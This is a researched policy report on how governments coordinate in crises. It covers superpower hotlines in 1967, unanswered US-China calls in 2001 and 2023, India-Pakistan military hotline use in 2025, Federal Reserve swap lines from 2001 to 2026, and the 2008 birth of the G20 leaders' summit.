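Israel attacked on June 5. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the exchanges records that an aide woke Johnson with the news at 4:30 a.m. Washington time, and that the first contact between the leaders, a message from Kosygin, arrived three and a half hours later, at 7:59. Johnson's reply reached Moscow at 8:59, according to the notes on Johnson (1967), *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*.

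The opening was still clumsy. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense, discovered that morning that the hotline ended at the Pentagon, not the White House, and ordered a quick connection. Nearly four years of tests had shown that the machines worked, but nobody had checked whether a message could reach the president. The Soviets would not start until they knew Johnson was at the machine. The American operators asked Moscow how to address Kosygin, and Johnson's reply was addressed to "Comrade Kosygin", which made the Soviets wonder whether he was mocking them. Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador to Moscow, tells that story in the State Department's 1968 *Memorandum of Conversation*.

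Diplomats at the United Nations settled the terms of the ceasefire while the hotline exchange was still under way. On the morning of June 6, Johnson suggested a ceasefire with a prompt withdrawal of troops, and Kosygin took eight hours to answer. In the meantime, the Soviet and American ambassadors to the United Nations agreed on a ceasefire with no withdrawal. In Thompson's view, Kosygin already wanted to get out of that agreement, and the Americans were happy to hold him to it. Simon and Simon instead read Kosygin's late message as confirming a deal that Johnson knew about. Moscow's messages to its own mission in New York were so slow that a deputy foreign minister eventually telephoned on an open line.

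The exchange that officials praised most came on June 8, after Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS *Liberty*. American carriers sent planes toward the ship, and Moscow might have taken them for an attack on Egypt. Johnson sent an explanation at 11:17 a.m., and it reached Moscow seven minutes later. Kosygin replied that he had passed the news to Egypt, and his answer reached Johnson at 12:30.

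The documents reprinted in Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* make this success look a little less clear-cut. A State Department official had already telephoned the same news to the Soviet embassy at 10:15, an hour before the hotline message was sent. The message described investigation as the "sole purpose" of the flight, although the fleet's commander had authorized the pilots to destroy attackers if necessary. By 11:25 the planes had orders to turn back. Thompson nevertheless said that the message made a big impression in Moscow, which is easy to believe because the Americans had volunteered information about their own forces.

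On June 10, as Israeli troops advanced in Syria, Kosygin warned that the Soviet Union would take "necessary actions", including military ones, unless Israel stopped within hours. Readers can time each step from the source notes in the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*.

| June 10, 1967 (a.m., Washington) | Kosygin's message sent | Johnson receives translation | Johnson approves reply | Reply sent |
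|---|---|---|---|---|
| First exchange | 8:48 | 9:05 | 9:30 | 9:39 |
| Second exchange | 9:44 | 10:05 | 10:50 | 10:58 |
| Third exchange | 11:31 | 11:43 | 11:54 | 11:58 |

Delivery and translation took 12 to 21 minutes each time. Johnson and his advisers took 81 minutes to settle their three replies, just over half the total time between Kosygin's messages and the American answers. Kosygin was faster at least once, sending his second message five minutes after Johnson's first reply.

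Johnson answered calmly and made no written threat. But during the exchange, he ordered the Sixth Fleet to turn toward the eastern Mediterranean. Saunders writes in *Memorandum for the Record* that the CIA director expected Soviet submarines to report the turn to Moscow at once.

Johnson also used the hotline to relay a mistaken Israeli assurance that the firing had stopped, and Kosygin replied that Israel was still attacking. An American official warned the Israeli ambassador that Washington would lose credibility with the Russians if the assurance was false. The most practical help came from Kosygin's direct line to Damascus, where the United States no longer had an embassy. Johnson asked him to press the Syrians, and Kosygin confirmed that he had done so.

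Fighting died down on June 10, which Miller attributes at least partly to Israel having finished capturing the Golan Heights. The superpowers had agreed on ceasefire terms about a day and a half after Johnson's 4:30 a.m. call, and the terms took effect a little over five days after the call. Monitoring of the ceasefire was weak, and on June 10 the Israeli foreign minister was still complaining that nobody on the ground could verify who was shooting.

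*Hot Line Agreements*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, records that Washington and Moscow used the hotline again during the Arab–Israeli war of October 1973. But a leader with a hotline may still prefer another route. The gravest Soviet message of that war, a warning on October 24 that Moscow might act alone, went through Ambassador Dobrynin, who read it over the telephone to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. The Americans raised the alert level of their forces worldwide that night.

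### Calls that China did not take

American officials considered a hotline to Beijing as early as 1971, and the two governments agreed on one in April 1998. On April 1, 2001, an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided about 70 miles off Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane, with 24 people aboard, made an emergency landing at a Chinese air base.

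The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers from his time commanding American forces in the Pacific, but they did not take his calls. He got his first meeting at the foreign ministry about twelve hours after the collision. The two governments agreed on terms on day 10, in a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" about the pilot's death and about the landing without verbal clearance. China released the crew on day 11.

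The usual explanation for the silence is that Chinese officials below the top cannot discuss a crisis with foreigners until the leadership has a position, and that the leadership first had to hear from its own military what had happened. Kurt Campbell, then the White House coordinator for Asia, complained in 2021 that hotlines to China had rung in empty rooms.

On February 4, 2023, an American fighter shot down a Chinese high-altitude balloon off South Carolina after the balloon had crossed the United States. According to the Pentagon, Secretary of Defense Lloyd Austin asked that day for a secure call with his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, and China declined. The refusal was deliberate. The Chinese defense ministry later said the shootdown had not created a proper atmosphere for a conversation.

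The two governments were in contact through diplomats. American diplomats had raised the balloon with the Chinese embassy on February 1, and Secretary of State Antony Blinken had discussed it with Wang Yi, China's most senior diplomat, on February 3. But the military channel stayed closed. The two countries' top officers did not speak until December 21, 320 days after the shootdown, and their defense ministers did not speak until 437 days after it. Both calls followed a meeting in November 2023 at which the two presidents agreed to resume military talks.

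Beijing is less keen on these hotlines than Washington. Chinese officials have compared them to seat belts that encourage people to drive too fast. If the United States can always telephone after an accident, they argue, it will keep flying close to the Chinese coast. On this view, refusing to answer keeps the flights risky and registers a protest.

A hotline can work perfectly and still be useless. Somebody has to pick up, that person must be allowed to disturb a superior, and the superior needs both the authority and the will to respond. China's defense minister, for instance, does not command military operations, which are under the Central Military Commission, headed by Xi Jinping. Even the 1963 memorandum requires each government only to keep the link running and deliver messages promptly to its leader, not to reply.

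Giving Chinese duty officers permission to confirm facts before the leadership had met might have shortened the wait in 2001, but it would not have helped in 2023, when the leadership had already decided. A channel for AI incidents could face the same two problems.

Hostility alone does not explain why a hotline goes unanswered. The Independent's *Hello?* reports that in 2022, during Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Russian defense officials answered an American test call on a new line for avoiding accidental clashes.

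### India and Pakistan, May 2025

India and Pakistan have hotlines at more than one level. Miller notes that observers have described the one between their foreign ministries as moribund. But staff officers normally speak every week on the hotline between the directors general of military operations (DGMOs), the senior officers who run each army's operations. In February 2021 the two DGMOs used it to renew a ceasefire along the line that divides Kashmir.

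On April 22, 2025, gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, near Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. Early on May 7, India struck targets in Pakistan, and four days of air, missile and drone attacks followed. India's director general of military operations, Lieutenant General Rajiv Ghai, said afterwards that he had tried to explain the first strikes to his counterpart, but that the Pakistani side had brusquely turned him down.

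According to the Indian foreign ministry's timeline, Pakistan's embassy in New Delhi asked for a call between the DGMOs at 12:37 p.m. Indian time on May 10. The Pakistani side had technical trouble connecting through the hotline, and the two armies then set a time when Ghai would be free. His counterpart, Major General Kashif Abdullah, reached him at 3:35 p.m., and they agreed to stop all firing at 5 p.m. The ceasefire began 85 minutes after the call started and less than four and a half hours after the request.

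India and Pakistan agreed on truce terms and acted on them about three and a half days after the first Indian strikes. That night, each side accused the other of violations, which no outside body checked. The two directors general of military operations (DGMOs) spoke again on May 12, and the truce held.

Outsiders' share of the credit is disputed. President Donald Trump announced the ceasefire on social media before either government did, and said the United States had mediated it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said he and Vice President JD Vance had spent 48 hours talking to leaders on both sides. Pakistan thanked Trump, but India insists that the two armies agreed to the ceasefire directly, at Pakistan's request, after Indian strikes on Pakistani air bases.

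These accounts conflict less than the governments suggest. American pressure, Indian strikes or both may explain why Pakistan asked for the call on May 10 and why India took it, but not how the firing stopped so soon afterwards. That required two officers who knew each other's role, could give orders to their own forces and only had to agree on a time. The call could settle little else, and the political disputes behind the fighting remained.

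### What makes a hotline useful

Scholars disagree about how much hotlines help, but the cases suggest some conditions for success, including a shared idea of what the line is for. In 1962 the United States saw no need to list the situations in which leaders might use the link. Kosygin then treated it as one tool among many, and later told Johnson that they did not need yearly summits because Johnson could use the hotline whenever he wanted to talk. A 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents reduced the ambiguity by naming some events, such as missile launches, that each side should explain over the line. In *Close Calls*, Taylor and Bean (2022) find that the institutions behind nuclear hotlines still hold competing ideas of what "communication" means.

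Routine use also seems to help. When people use a line every week, they know the voices at the other end, and a call alarms nobody. American and Russian air commanders in Syria used theirs as often as ten or twelve times a day in 2017. Since 1988, Washington and Moscow have also run nuclear risk reduction centers, separate from the leaders' hotline, to handle notices required by arms agreements. Time reports that the American center has received thousands of notifications a year. A leaders' hotline, however, gets some of its force from being rarely used. The 1963 link accommodates this by leaving routine contact to its operators, who talk constantly.

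Authentication (proof of who sent a message) matters most when a false message could start a war, and the matching tapes were a simple way to provide it. It is harder to ensure that someone with authority is at each end of the line. In 1967 the Soviets insisted that Johnson be at the machine, which was awkward but reasonable.

The rest of the government also has to keep up with the hotline. On June 10, 1967, a KGB officer had instructions to sound out an American official over lunch about how Washington would respond to Soviet intervention, but the leaders had finished their exchange before the two men ate. Simon and Simon conclude that a hotline can move faster than the contacts leaders rely on for information, and that written messages between heads of government are a poor way to negotiate. In DW's *Ukraine war*, the Cold War historian Bernd Greiner doubts that a hotline can do much when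 ordinary contacts between soldiers and diplomats have broken off.

Sceptics add that leaders can send any message over a hotline, including threats and lies. Kosygin used it for an ultimatum in 1967, and Kissinger wrote that he used it during the India–Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure". Egilsson's *The Origins, Use and Development of Hot Line Diplomacy* argues that governments have come to value hotlines more for prestige than for their usefulness in a crisis. Miller accepts much of the criticism but still regards the hotline as an inexpensive precaution. That seems right for stopping an accident or a misreading, when the message is short and minutes matter.

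The evidence for this comes from a small number of individual cases, not from experiments or statistical comparisons. Simon and Simon count 11 known episodes in which Washington or Moscow used the hotline during the Cold War, and in 2017 scholars had ready access to the messages from only one of them, the June 1967 war. Comparing pairs of states with and without hotlines would not settle the question, because governments tend to install them where they already expect trouble. A better study would compare crises between the same two governments and record who called, who answered and how long each reply took.

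## Central bank swap lines

Central banks have coordinated faster than almost any other part of government. On September 12, 2001, the day after the attacks on New York and Washington, the US Federal Reserve lent $5.4 billion to the European Central Bank. The written agreement is dated the following day.

The loan used a swap line, an agreement by which one central bank lends its currency to another against the other's currency. *The Federal Reserve's Foreign Exchange Swap Lines* (Fleming and Klagge 2010) explains that many foreign banks own dollar assets but have few customers who deposit dollars. They borrow the dollars from other banks, often for short periods. When those lenders become afraid to lend, a foreign bank's own central bank can create euros or yen for it, but not dollars. Many central banks' reserves before the 2008 crisis were smaller than the amounts they later needed to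 borrow. If they had bought dollars in the market, they would have competed with the banks they were trying to help.

### How a swap works

Suppose the ECB wants $10 billion for 28 days, when one euro buys $1.25.

1. The Fed credits $10 billion to the ECB's account in New York, and the ECB credits €8 billion to the Fed's account in Frankfurt.
2. The ECB lends the dollars to European banks at, say, 3 percent a year, and takes securities from them as collateral.
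3. After 28 days the banks repay the $10 billion with $23.3 million in interest.
4. The ECB pays both sums to the Fed and gets its €8 billion back.

The two central banks fix the exchange rate for the last step at the start. If the euro has fallen to $1.10 by then, the ECB still pays $10 billion for its €8 billion, and neither side gains or loses from the change in the exchange rate. Under the 2007 to 2010 swap lines, the Fed paid no interest on the foreign money and left it untouched at the other central bank.

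The ECB bears the risk that the banks it lends to won't repay. If a bank fails owing $500 million and its collateral sells for only $450 million, the ECB loses $50 million and still repays the Fed in full. The Fed would lose money only if the ECB refused to pay and the euro had fallen. If the euro were worth $1.10, the €8 billion held by the Fed would be worth $8.8 billion, $1.2 billion less than the $10 billion it lent.

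This arrangement saves time, because the Fed does not have to examine a single European bank before it lends.

### Two starts, 2001 and 2007

The table counts days from each trigger. First use means the first draw or auction on the new terms.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Days to announcement | Days to first use |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECB line, 2001 | Attacks of September 11 | 2 | 1 |
| British and Canadian lines, 2001 | Same | 3 | Never used |
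| First ECB and Swiss lines, 2007 | BNP Paribas freezes three funds, August 9 | 125 | 130 |
| Seven new partners, higher limits, 2008 | Lehman Brothers' bankruptcy, September 15 | 3 to 14, in four rounds | 3 |
| Limits removed, 2008 | Same | 28 | 30 |
| Four emerging economies, 2008 | Same | 44 | 78 (South Korea) |
| Cheaper and longer loans, 2020 | Pandemic declared, March 11 | 4 | 6 |
| Nine temporary lines, 2020 | Same | 8 | About 15 |
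| Daily lending, 2023 | Silicon Valley Bank's failure, March 10 | 9 | 10 |

The Fed's chairman, the president of its New York branch and the Treasury secretary were all abroad on September 11, 2001. According to the New Bagehot Project's *United States*, a case study of the 2001 lines, the Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets the Fed's interest rates, met on each of the next three days and approved one swap line a day: $50 billion for the ECB, $10 billion for the Bank of Canada and $30 billion for the Bank of England. The ECB's debt peaked at $19.5 billion after its first two draws, and it had repaid everything by September 17.

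The swap lines required no new law because the Federal Reserve Act already allowed them, and the FOMC's standing rules let the chairman approve a draw of any size if there was no time to consult the other members. Officials had considered routing dollars through the Bank for International Settlements, a Swiss-based bank for central banks, but Roger Ferguson, the Fed's vice chairman, recalled that they found this too complicated.

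In 2007 the Federal Reserve and the ECB had the same powers as before, and a precedent, but they took four months to set up a swap line. The trouble began on August 9, when the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer value them. The FOMC approved a $20 billion line for the ECB on December 6 and announced it on December 12, together with a $4 billion line for the Swiss National Bank. The ECB held its first dollar auction on December 17.

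*The Federal Reserve's Swap Lines* (Sheets, Truman and Lowery, 2018) suggests one reason for the delay. Sheets, Truman and Lowery, all American officials involved in the response, recall that the ECB wanted to appear to be helping solve an American problem rather than acting as a full partner in a shared one. Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, told the FOMC on December 6 that the Fed had thought "for some time" that a line would help, and that the ECB had agreed that day to take one. The slow start of the crisis probably mattered as well. Funding costs jumped in August, eased during the fall and rose again in late November, so policymakers could hope that the problem would go away. Legal authority and good contacts let central banks act within a day, but they must first agree that they share the emergency.

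### Five enlargements in four weeks

When Lehman Brothers, a large American investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008, the swap lines had a combined limit of $67 billion.

On September 18 the Fed extended swap lines to Japan, Britain and Canada and raised the limits for the ECB and Switzerland, bringing the total to $247 billion. European central banks began lending dollars overnight the same day. Australia, Sweden, Norway and Denmark joined on September 24, adding $30 billion. On September 26 the Fed added $13 billion for the ECB and Switzerland to ease the strain banks face at the end of a quarter (Federal Reserve, 2008). On September 29 William Dudley, who ran the New York Fed's market operations, told the FOMC, "Things are breaking." The Fed more than doubled the total limit that day, from $290 billion to $620 billion.

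On October 13 the Fed removed the limits on its swap lines with the ECB, the Bank of England and the Swiss National Bank, and a day later it did the same for the Bank of Japan. Banks in those places could now borrow as many dollars as they had collateral for. Outstanding loans grew from $62 billion in mid-September to about $500 billion at the end of October. They passed $580 billion in December, when they made up more than a quarter of the Fed's assets.

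The central banks published these measures together, in similar language. The releases of September 26 and October 13 came out at 2 a.m. in Washington, which was 8 a.m. in Frankfurt, so European bankers had the news at the start of their working day.

Agreement was clearly easier because the central banks could settle on a modest sum and raise it a few days later. But the quick first step also makes their response look faster than it was. Fleming and Klagge's auction figures show that European banks had been asking for far more dollars than the ECB could offer since the spring of 2008. Measured to the point when supply met demand, the response took 28 days from Lehman's bankruptcy, or 431 days from the BNP Paribas announcement.

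### The interest-rate cut of October 8

Between the fourth and fifth enlargements, six central banks cut interest rates together. On October 8, 2008, 23 days after Lehman failed, the Fed, the ECB and the central banks of Britain, Canada, Sweden and Switzerland announced the cuts in a joint statement. The Fed cut its rate from 2 percent to 1.5, the ECB from 4.25 to 3.75 and the Bank of England from 5 to 4.5. The Bank of Japan, whose rate was already 0.5 percent, expressed support. China's central bank lowered its rates the same day but did not sign the statement.

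No governor could promise an interest rate cut alone, because each central bank had its own decision-making body. Bernanke and his counterparts discussed the idea privately by telephone, and each then took it to his own bank's decision-makers. The FOMC voted in an unscheduled conference call on October 7, 2008. The Bank of England's committee moved its announcement from October 9 to October 8. The central banks all announced their decisions at 7 a.m. Washington time that day.

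Once each committee had voted, only the announcement remained, and anyone could check compliance by looking up the new rates. For the ECB, the decision was the hard part, since it had raised its rate only three months earlier. The joint cut did not calm investors, and the main index of American shares fell by about 18 percent that week. The cut may still have softened the recession that followed, but that cannot be judged from the days just after it.

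### How the Fed chose four emerging economies

Until late October every partner was a rich economy. That month Guillermo Ortiz, the governor of the Bank of Mexico, asked Fed officials for a swap line during the annual meetings of the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Brazil, South Korea and Singapore were interested too. The FOMC approved all four lines a little over two weeks later. The Federal Reserve's *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on October 28-29, 2008* (2008), a verbatim transcript, records the argument.

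Nathan Sheets, the head of the Fed's international division, gave three tests for offering a country a swap line. Its economy had to be large enough for its troubles to spread, its policies had to have been sound, and the swap line had to be likely to help. Mexico, Brazil and South Korea met the first test because each produced around $1 trillion a year, and Singapore met it as a major financial center. Iceland had asked for $1 billion to $2 billion and failed the last test, because its banks owed about $170 billion and so small a sum would not have restored confidence in them. Sheets admitted that any choice between countries would be partly arbitrary.

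Diplomacy also played a part. The staff had consulted the Treasury and the State Department, and Bernanke had spoken to both secretaries. He said they agreed that these were the right four countries from an economic and a diplomatic perspective. Richard Fisher, the president of the Dallas Fed and a former trade negotiator, called Mexico a national security risk and mentioned the trade talks with South Korea. Most of the discussion was about damage to the American economy, but these remarks are exceptions to the claim in Axios' *How a swap line for Persian Gulf allies would break with the past* (2026) that geopolitical considerations were not an explicit part of the Fed's thinking in the transcripts of 2007 and 2008.

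Charles Plosser, the president of the Philadelphia Fed, disliked asking the State Department which countries could have a line. He also feared a "very slippery slope", with excluded countries joining forces to demand the same treatment. Other countries had already asked for one, and Sheets said the staff had done everything it could to discourage them.

The Fed could refer those countries to the IMF, which was about to approve a new fast loan with few conditions. That morning, Bernanke and the IMF's head, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, had agreed to announce the loan and the swap lines together the next day. Sheets said that a week earlier he would have thought such speed impossible for the IMF. Plosser asked why the four countries getting swap lines could not borrow from the IMF too. The reply was that the IMF could lend at most $250 billion, and lending the four countries $30 billion each would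 use almost half of that. Their governments were also very reluctant to borrow from the IMF again. That reluctance turned out to be widespread, and no country ever used the new loan.

The Fed also accepted the four countries' own currencies as collateral, rather than their US government bonds, because it wanted to announce quickly. Jeffrey Lacker, president of the Richmond Fed, had asked why it should not take the bonds, which would have been safer for the Fed than pesos or won. Bernanke answered that this would mean renegotiating from the beginning, and he hoped to announce the next day. Others thought that asking for bonds would insult the four countries, since Canada and Sweden had not had to provide them.

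The committee relied on other safeguards. Each draw could not exceed $5 billion and needed approval from the Foreign Currency Subcommittee, a small group of FOMC members. The borrowing central bank had to announce that it had drawn and how it had allocated the dollars. If it failed to repay, the New York Fed could take other assets the country kept there.

The vote was unanimous, although Plosser and Gary Stern of the Minneapolis Fed agreed only reluctantly. Timothy Geithner, then president of the New York Fed, wanted the subcommittee to be able to add countries, because such decisions sometimes had to be made quickly. Most of the members who spoke on this point were willing to let the subcommittee decide the size of a loan but preferred that the full committee choose the countries.

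Sheets and colleagues report that only South Korea drew heavily on its line, peaking at just over $16 billion in early 2009. Under the $5 billion rule, South Korea needed at least four approvals to draw that much. Mexico drew $3.2 billion once as a precaution, and Brazil and Singapore drew nothing.

### Standing lines

The Fed closed the lines on February 1, 2010, but reopened some of them in May, when the Greek debt crisis made dollars scarce in Europe. The ECB, the Bank of England and the Bank of Japan had asked it to, according to the New Bagehot Project. On October 31, 2013, the Fed and five partners (the ECB and the central banks of Britain, Canada, Japan and Switzerland) made their lines permanent, though no crisis had prompted the decision. This gave the six banks a form of standing authority, so they would not need to negotiate a line in a later panic.

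The World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic on March 11, 2020. On Sunday, March 15, the six central banks in the standing swap network announced cheaper dollar loans and added a maturity of about three months. The Bank of Japan held the first auction on the new terms on March 17. The amount the Fed had outstanding through the lines rose from almost nothing on March 18 to $206 billion a week later, and peaked at about $449 billion in late May. The announcement came four days after the pandemic declaration, or 20 days after the fall in share prices on February 24. Both counts measure how long the central banks took to improve an existing service, because banks could already borrow dollars at weekly auctions before the crisis.

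On March 19, the Fed gave temporary lines to nine other central banks that had no standing line, four days after it had improved the terms for its permanent partners. All nine, including those of Mexico, Brazil, South Korea and Singapore, had also received lines in 2008. Those agreements had expired, but the Fed had already made the difficult decision about which central banks to trust.

On March 31, 2020, the Fed also created a facility that lets foreign central banks temporarily exchange US government bonds for dollars. It closely resembles what Lacker suggested in 2008. The Fed opened it to many more countries than have swap lines, since these bonds are safer collateral than most currencies.

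In March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank failed, and nine days later the Swiss authorities arranged the sale of Credit Suisse, a large bank that was running out of cash. The same evening the Fed and its five standing partners announced that, starting the next morning, they would offer one-week dollar loans every day instead of once a week. Banks hardly used them. Reuters' *Some European officials weigh if they can rely on Fed for dollars* recalls that the Fed did provide tens of billions of dollars to the Swiss central bank that year. Most of that money probably came through the bond facility, which lent up to $60 billion that week, while lending through the swap lines stayed below $1 billion.

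### Did dollars become cheaper?

One test compares the rates that foreign and American banks reported paying to borrow dollars from other banks for three months. In normal times the rates are nearly the same. Fleming and Klagge found that the gap was close to zero until August 2007, then opened, and closed again after the first lines and auctions in December. It reopened in April 2008, when the limits were holding back supply, and reached a record after Lehman's bankruptcy. The October 13 announcement that the limits would be removed had little visible effect. The gap began to shrink in early November, once the larger loans had reached the banks, and by late January 2009 it was between 0.02 and 0.06 percentage points.

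This pattern suggests that the money mattered more than the promise of it, but the comparison cannot separate the effect of the swap lines from the effects of everything else governments did. In mid-October 2008, the United States also began guaranteeing new bank debt and putting $250 billion of public money into banks.

*Central Bank Swap Lines* (2022), by Saleem Bahaj and Ricardo Reis, offers a better comparison. On November 30, 2011, the Fed and its partners halved the surcharge on swap-line dollars, from one percentage point above a market benchmark to half a point. A bank that can borrow from its central bank at that price has little reason to pay much more elsewhere, so the surcharge should limit private rates. After the cut, the premium for obtaining dollars fell in currencies whose central banks had a swap line, relative to currencies whose central banks did not, and very high premiums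 became rarer. News that affected every currency cannot explain the difference. Measures that helped only the euro area might explain some of it, since the ECB announced very large three-year loans to its banks the following week.

The evidence is weaker for the four emerging economies. In *Selective Swap Arrangements and the Global Financial Crisis* (2010), Joshua Aizenman and Gurnain Pasricha compared them with similar countries that received no swap line. The four economies' currencies rose noticeably after the announcement, but the effect on their borrowing costs was much smaller, and the gains later disappeared. The study also found that American banks' exposure to an emerging economy best predicted whether it received a line. This fits the FOMC's stated purpose of protecting the American economy, although the official criteria were size and sound policy.

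### Who can still count on dollars

The Fed decides which central banks get a line, and China has never had one. China's central bank runs a separate network of swap lines, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *Central Bank Currency Swaps Tracker* maps alongside those of the Fed and the ECB. China also belongs to the Chiang Mai Initiative, a $240 billion pool of reserves shared with Japan, South Korea and Southeast Asian countries. Fast dollar lending has therefore been between central banks that already trusted each other, and is weak evidence of how quickly the American and Chinese authorities could arrange something similar.

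Since 2025 even close partners have had doubts about the Fed's swap lines. Early that year European officials discussed privately whether President Donald Trump's administration might press the Fed to suspend them. Reuters reported that the officials thought this very unlikely but could find no good substitute for the lines. Euro-area banks obtain about 17 percent of their funding in dollars. Some officials later considered pooling the dollar reserves of several countries, but the Irish broadcaster RTÉ judged that this would probably be too small for a market worth trillions of dollars.

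The U.S. Treasury has also begun to offer swaps, from a fund that the administration controls. It announced a $20 billion line for Argentina on October 9, 2025, and said three months later that Argentina had repaid it in full, according to The Global Treasurer's *Scott Bessent's 'Swap Diplomacy'* (2026). In April 2026 Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, confirmed that several Gulf allies had asked for lines after the closure of the Strait of Hormuz, and he presented new lines as support for the dollar's dominance. Lichfield and Rajaobelina-Phipps (2026), in *What swap, Gulf?*, point out that many reports confused these Treasury swaps with the Fed's. The distinction between the two may become less clear. Kevin Warsh, who voted for the four emerging-economy lines in 2008, said at his hearing to become Fed chairman that the Fed should not be strictly independent in international finance.

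The Fed's own lines were intact in late August 2026, when central bankers met at Jackson Hole, Wyoming. Koranyi, Schneider and Saphir reported in *Europe's central bankers fear more turbulence in testy U.S. relations* that Fed officials promised at the meeting to honor all their commitments. The European officials they interviewed had seen no hint of a threat to the lines and expected them to continue, but one worried that they "could be gone overnight". The Europeans were also angry that the Treasury had sold euros to support the yen around August 1 without the customary phone call beforehand.

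The FOMC renews the lines every year, and the administration has no formal vote on them. ECB President Christine Lagarde said in a speech on November 20, 2026, that the ECB's own swap lines would become easier to use, and that more than 30 central banks had shown interest in a permanent facility that lends euros against securities (Anadolu Ajansı, *ECB Başkanı Lagarde*). These measures can make euros easier to get in a panic, but a bank that owes dollars will still need the Fed.

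## Turning the G20 into a leaders' summit in 2008 and 2009

In the fall of 2008, central banks could lend each other dollars, but only governments could raise public spending or promise to keep tariffs low. The leaders of the large advanced and emerging economies first met as a group about a financial crisis in Washington on November 14–15, 2008, two months after Lehman Brothers failed.

### The finance ministers' G20

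The G7 (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) created the Group of Twenty, or G20, in September 1999, after a financial crisis that began in Asia. For its first nine years, the G20 was an annual meeting of finance ministers and central bank governors from 19 countries, including China, India and Brazil, and from the European Union. It has no founding treaty or permanent staff, and its promises are not legally binding. The country that holds the chair organizes that year's meetings, with help from the previous and next chairs.

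In *The G20 Leaders and Global Governance*, Woods (2010) credits the G20 with early agreement on how to restructure government debts, but finds that its influence then declined. Paul Martin, its first chairman, thought that the leaders should meet too. In 2005, as prime minister of Canada, he pressed President George W. Bush to invite them, according to a paper from the G20 Research Group, a University of Toronto project. Martin wanted a standing group for managing crises, but Bush did not take up the idea. The G8 (the G7 plus Russia) instead invited China, India, Brazil, Mexico and South Africa to parts of its own summits. Martin recalled the Chinese and Indian leaders waiting outside, coming in for lunch and then leaving so that the eight could resume.

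### From Lehman's failure to the summit

| Date | Days from Lehman's failure | Event |
|---|---|---|
| September 23, 2008 | 8 | French President Nicolas Sarkozy proposes a leaders' summit |
| October 10 | 25 | G7 ministers agree on a five-point plan for banks |
| October 11 | 26 | G20 ministers hold an emergency meeting; Bush attends |
| October 12 | 27 | Euro-area leaders agree in Paris to guarantee new bank debt |
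| October 18 | 33 | Bush, Sarkozy and the European Commission's president announce a summit |
| October 22 | 37 | Bush invites the G20 |
| November 8–9 | 54–55 | G20 ministers prepare the summit in São Paulo |
| November 14–15 | 60–61 | Washington summit |
| April 1–2, 2009 | 198–199 | London summit |

Finance ministries were in touch throughout, so the time to first contact was close to zero, but agreement took much longer. According to Truman's *International Coordination of Economic Policies in the Global Financial Crisis* (2019), governments failed for more than a year to agree on what was wrong, then acted without coordination for almost a month after Lehman's bankruptcy.

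The five-point plan that the G7 (2008) ministers issued on October 10 fits on one page. They promised to prevent the failure of systemically important banks, get lending moving again, help banks raise public and private capital, protect depositors and restart the market for mortgage securities. The plan gives no sums or deadlines, and GlobalCapital's *G7 unites around rescue plan* reported that each country would carry it out under its own laws. This made the plan quick to approve. A day later the policy committee of the IMF, which then had 185 member countries, endorsed the plan and repeated its commitments word for word.

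The G20 ministers met that evening at the IMF's headquarters, and Bush turned up unexpectedly. Associated Press' *Bush pledges unity with finance leaders* describes the session as an exchange of information, with no new measures. In the G20's *Communiqué of the Group of Twenty (G-20) at the 2008 Annual Meetings* (2008), the ministers promised to tell each other what they were doing, so that one country's rescue would not come at another's expense.

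If one country guarantees its banks' debts and its neighbor does not, money will flow out of the neighbor's banks. The 15 euro-area leaders addressed this risk in Paris on October 12. According to a draft that the Associated Press (2008) obtained, they would guarantee new bank debt of up to five years' maturity until the end of 2009. Chancellor Angela Merkel of Germany called the agreement a "tool box". DW's *Giving Credit* (2008) reported that France, Germany and Italy would announce their own packages the next day, and Germany's was to include up to €400 billion in guarantees. Britain, which is outside the euro area, had announced its plan on October 8, and other governments largely copied it.

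Governments took 25 to 27 days to agree on terms for rescuing banks. National packages followed within days because governments had already been preparing them.

On October 18, 2008, Bush met Sarkozy and José Manuel Barroso, the president of the European Commission, at Camp David for two and a half hours. They announced a series of summits, the first to take place in the United States soon after the presidential election of November 4. They had no date, venue or guest list (The Washington Times, 2008), but the White House settled all three in four days.

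Keith Hennessey, an economic adviser to Bush, recalls that a summit of this kind normally takes at least a year to plan and that this one took 24 days. Much of the work fell to deputy finance ministers and to sherpas, the personal representatives who negotiate for leaders before a summit. The finance ministers themselves were less important. Those of the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain and China all stayed away from the G20 meeting in São Paulo, according to *Prospects for the Meeting of G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Kirton 2008). Henry Paulson, the U.S. Treasury secretary, sent his under secretary, David McCormick, who was already leading the American negotiations together with Bush's sherpa, Daniel Price.

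Kirton describes a wide gap between the American hosts and the French. The Americans wanted to agree on principles first and leave the details to later meetings, while Sarkozy wanted quick decisions and, eventually, a global regulator. The Europeans made most of the concessions before the São Paulo meeting. They were divided among themselves, and China did not want to give an outsider authority over its banks.

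### Why the G20 and not another group

In early October a G7 or G8 meeting was more likely than a G20 one. According to GlobalCapital's *G7 seeks historic unity*, Sarkozy had called for a G7 summit, and the Italian prime minister said Bush had suggested a date, which the White House denied. Russia favored an urgent G8 meeting with the big emerging economies as guests. UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon offered to host a G8 summit in New York.

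In *Press Briefing by Daniel Price and David McCormick on the Summit* (2008), Price gave the American reasons for choosing the G20. Its members produced almost 90 percent of the world's output, and its officials already had channels for preparing a summit and continuing the work afterwards. Woods adds a reason for not using the IMF or the World Bank. Governments have given each a limited mandate and fixed procedures, which makes them hard to redirect quickly, and neither can instruct the other.

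The G7 also needed the emerging economies. China held almost $2 trillion in foreign reserves, and a G7 stimulus would achieve less if China, India and Brazil were cutting spending or raising tariffs.

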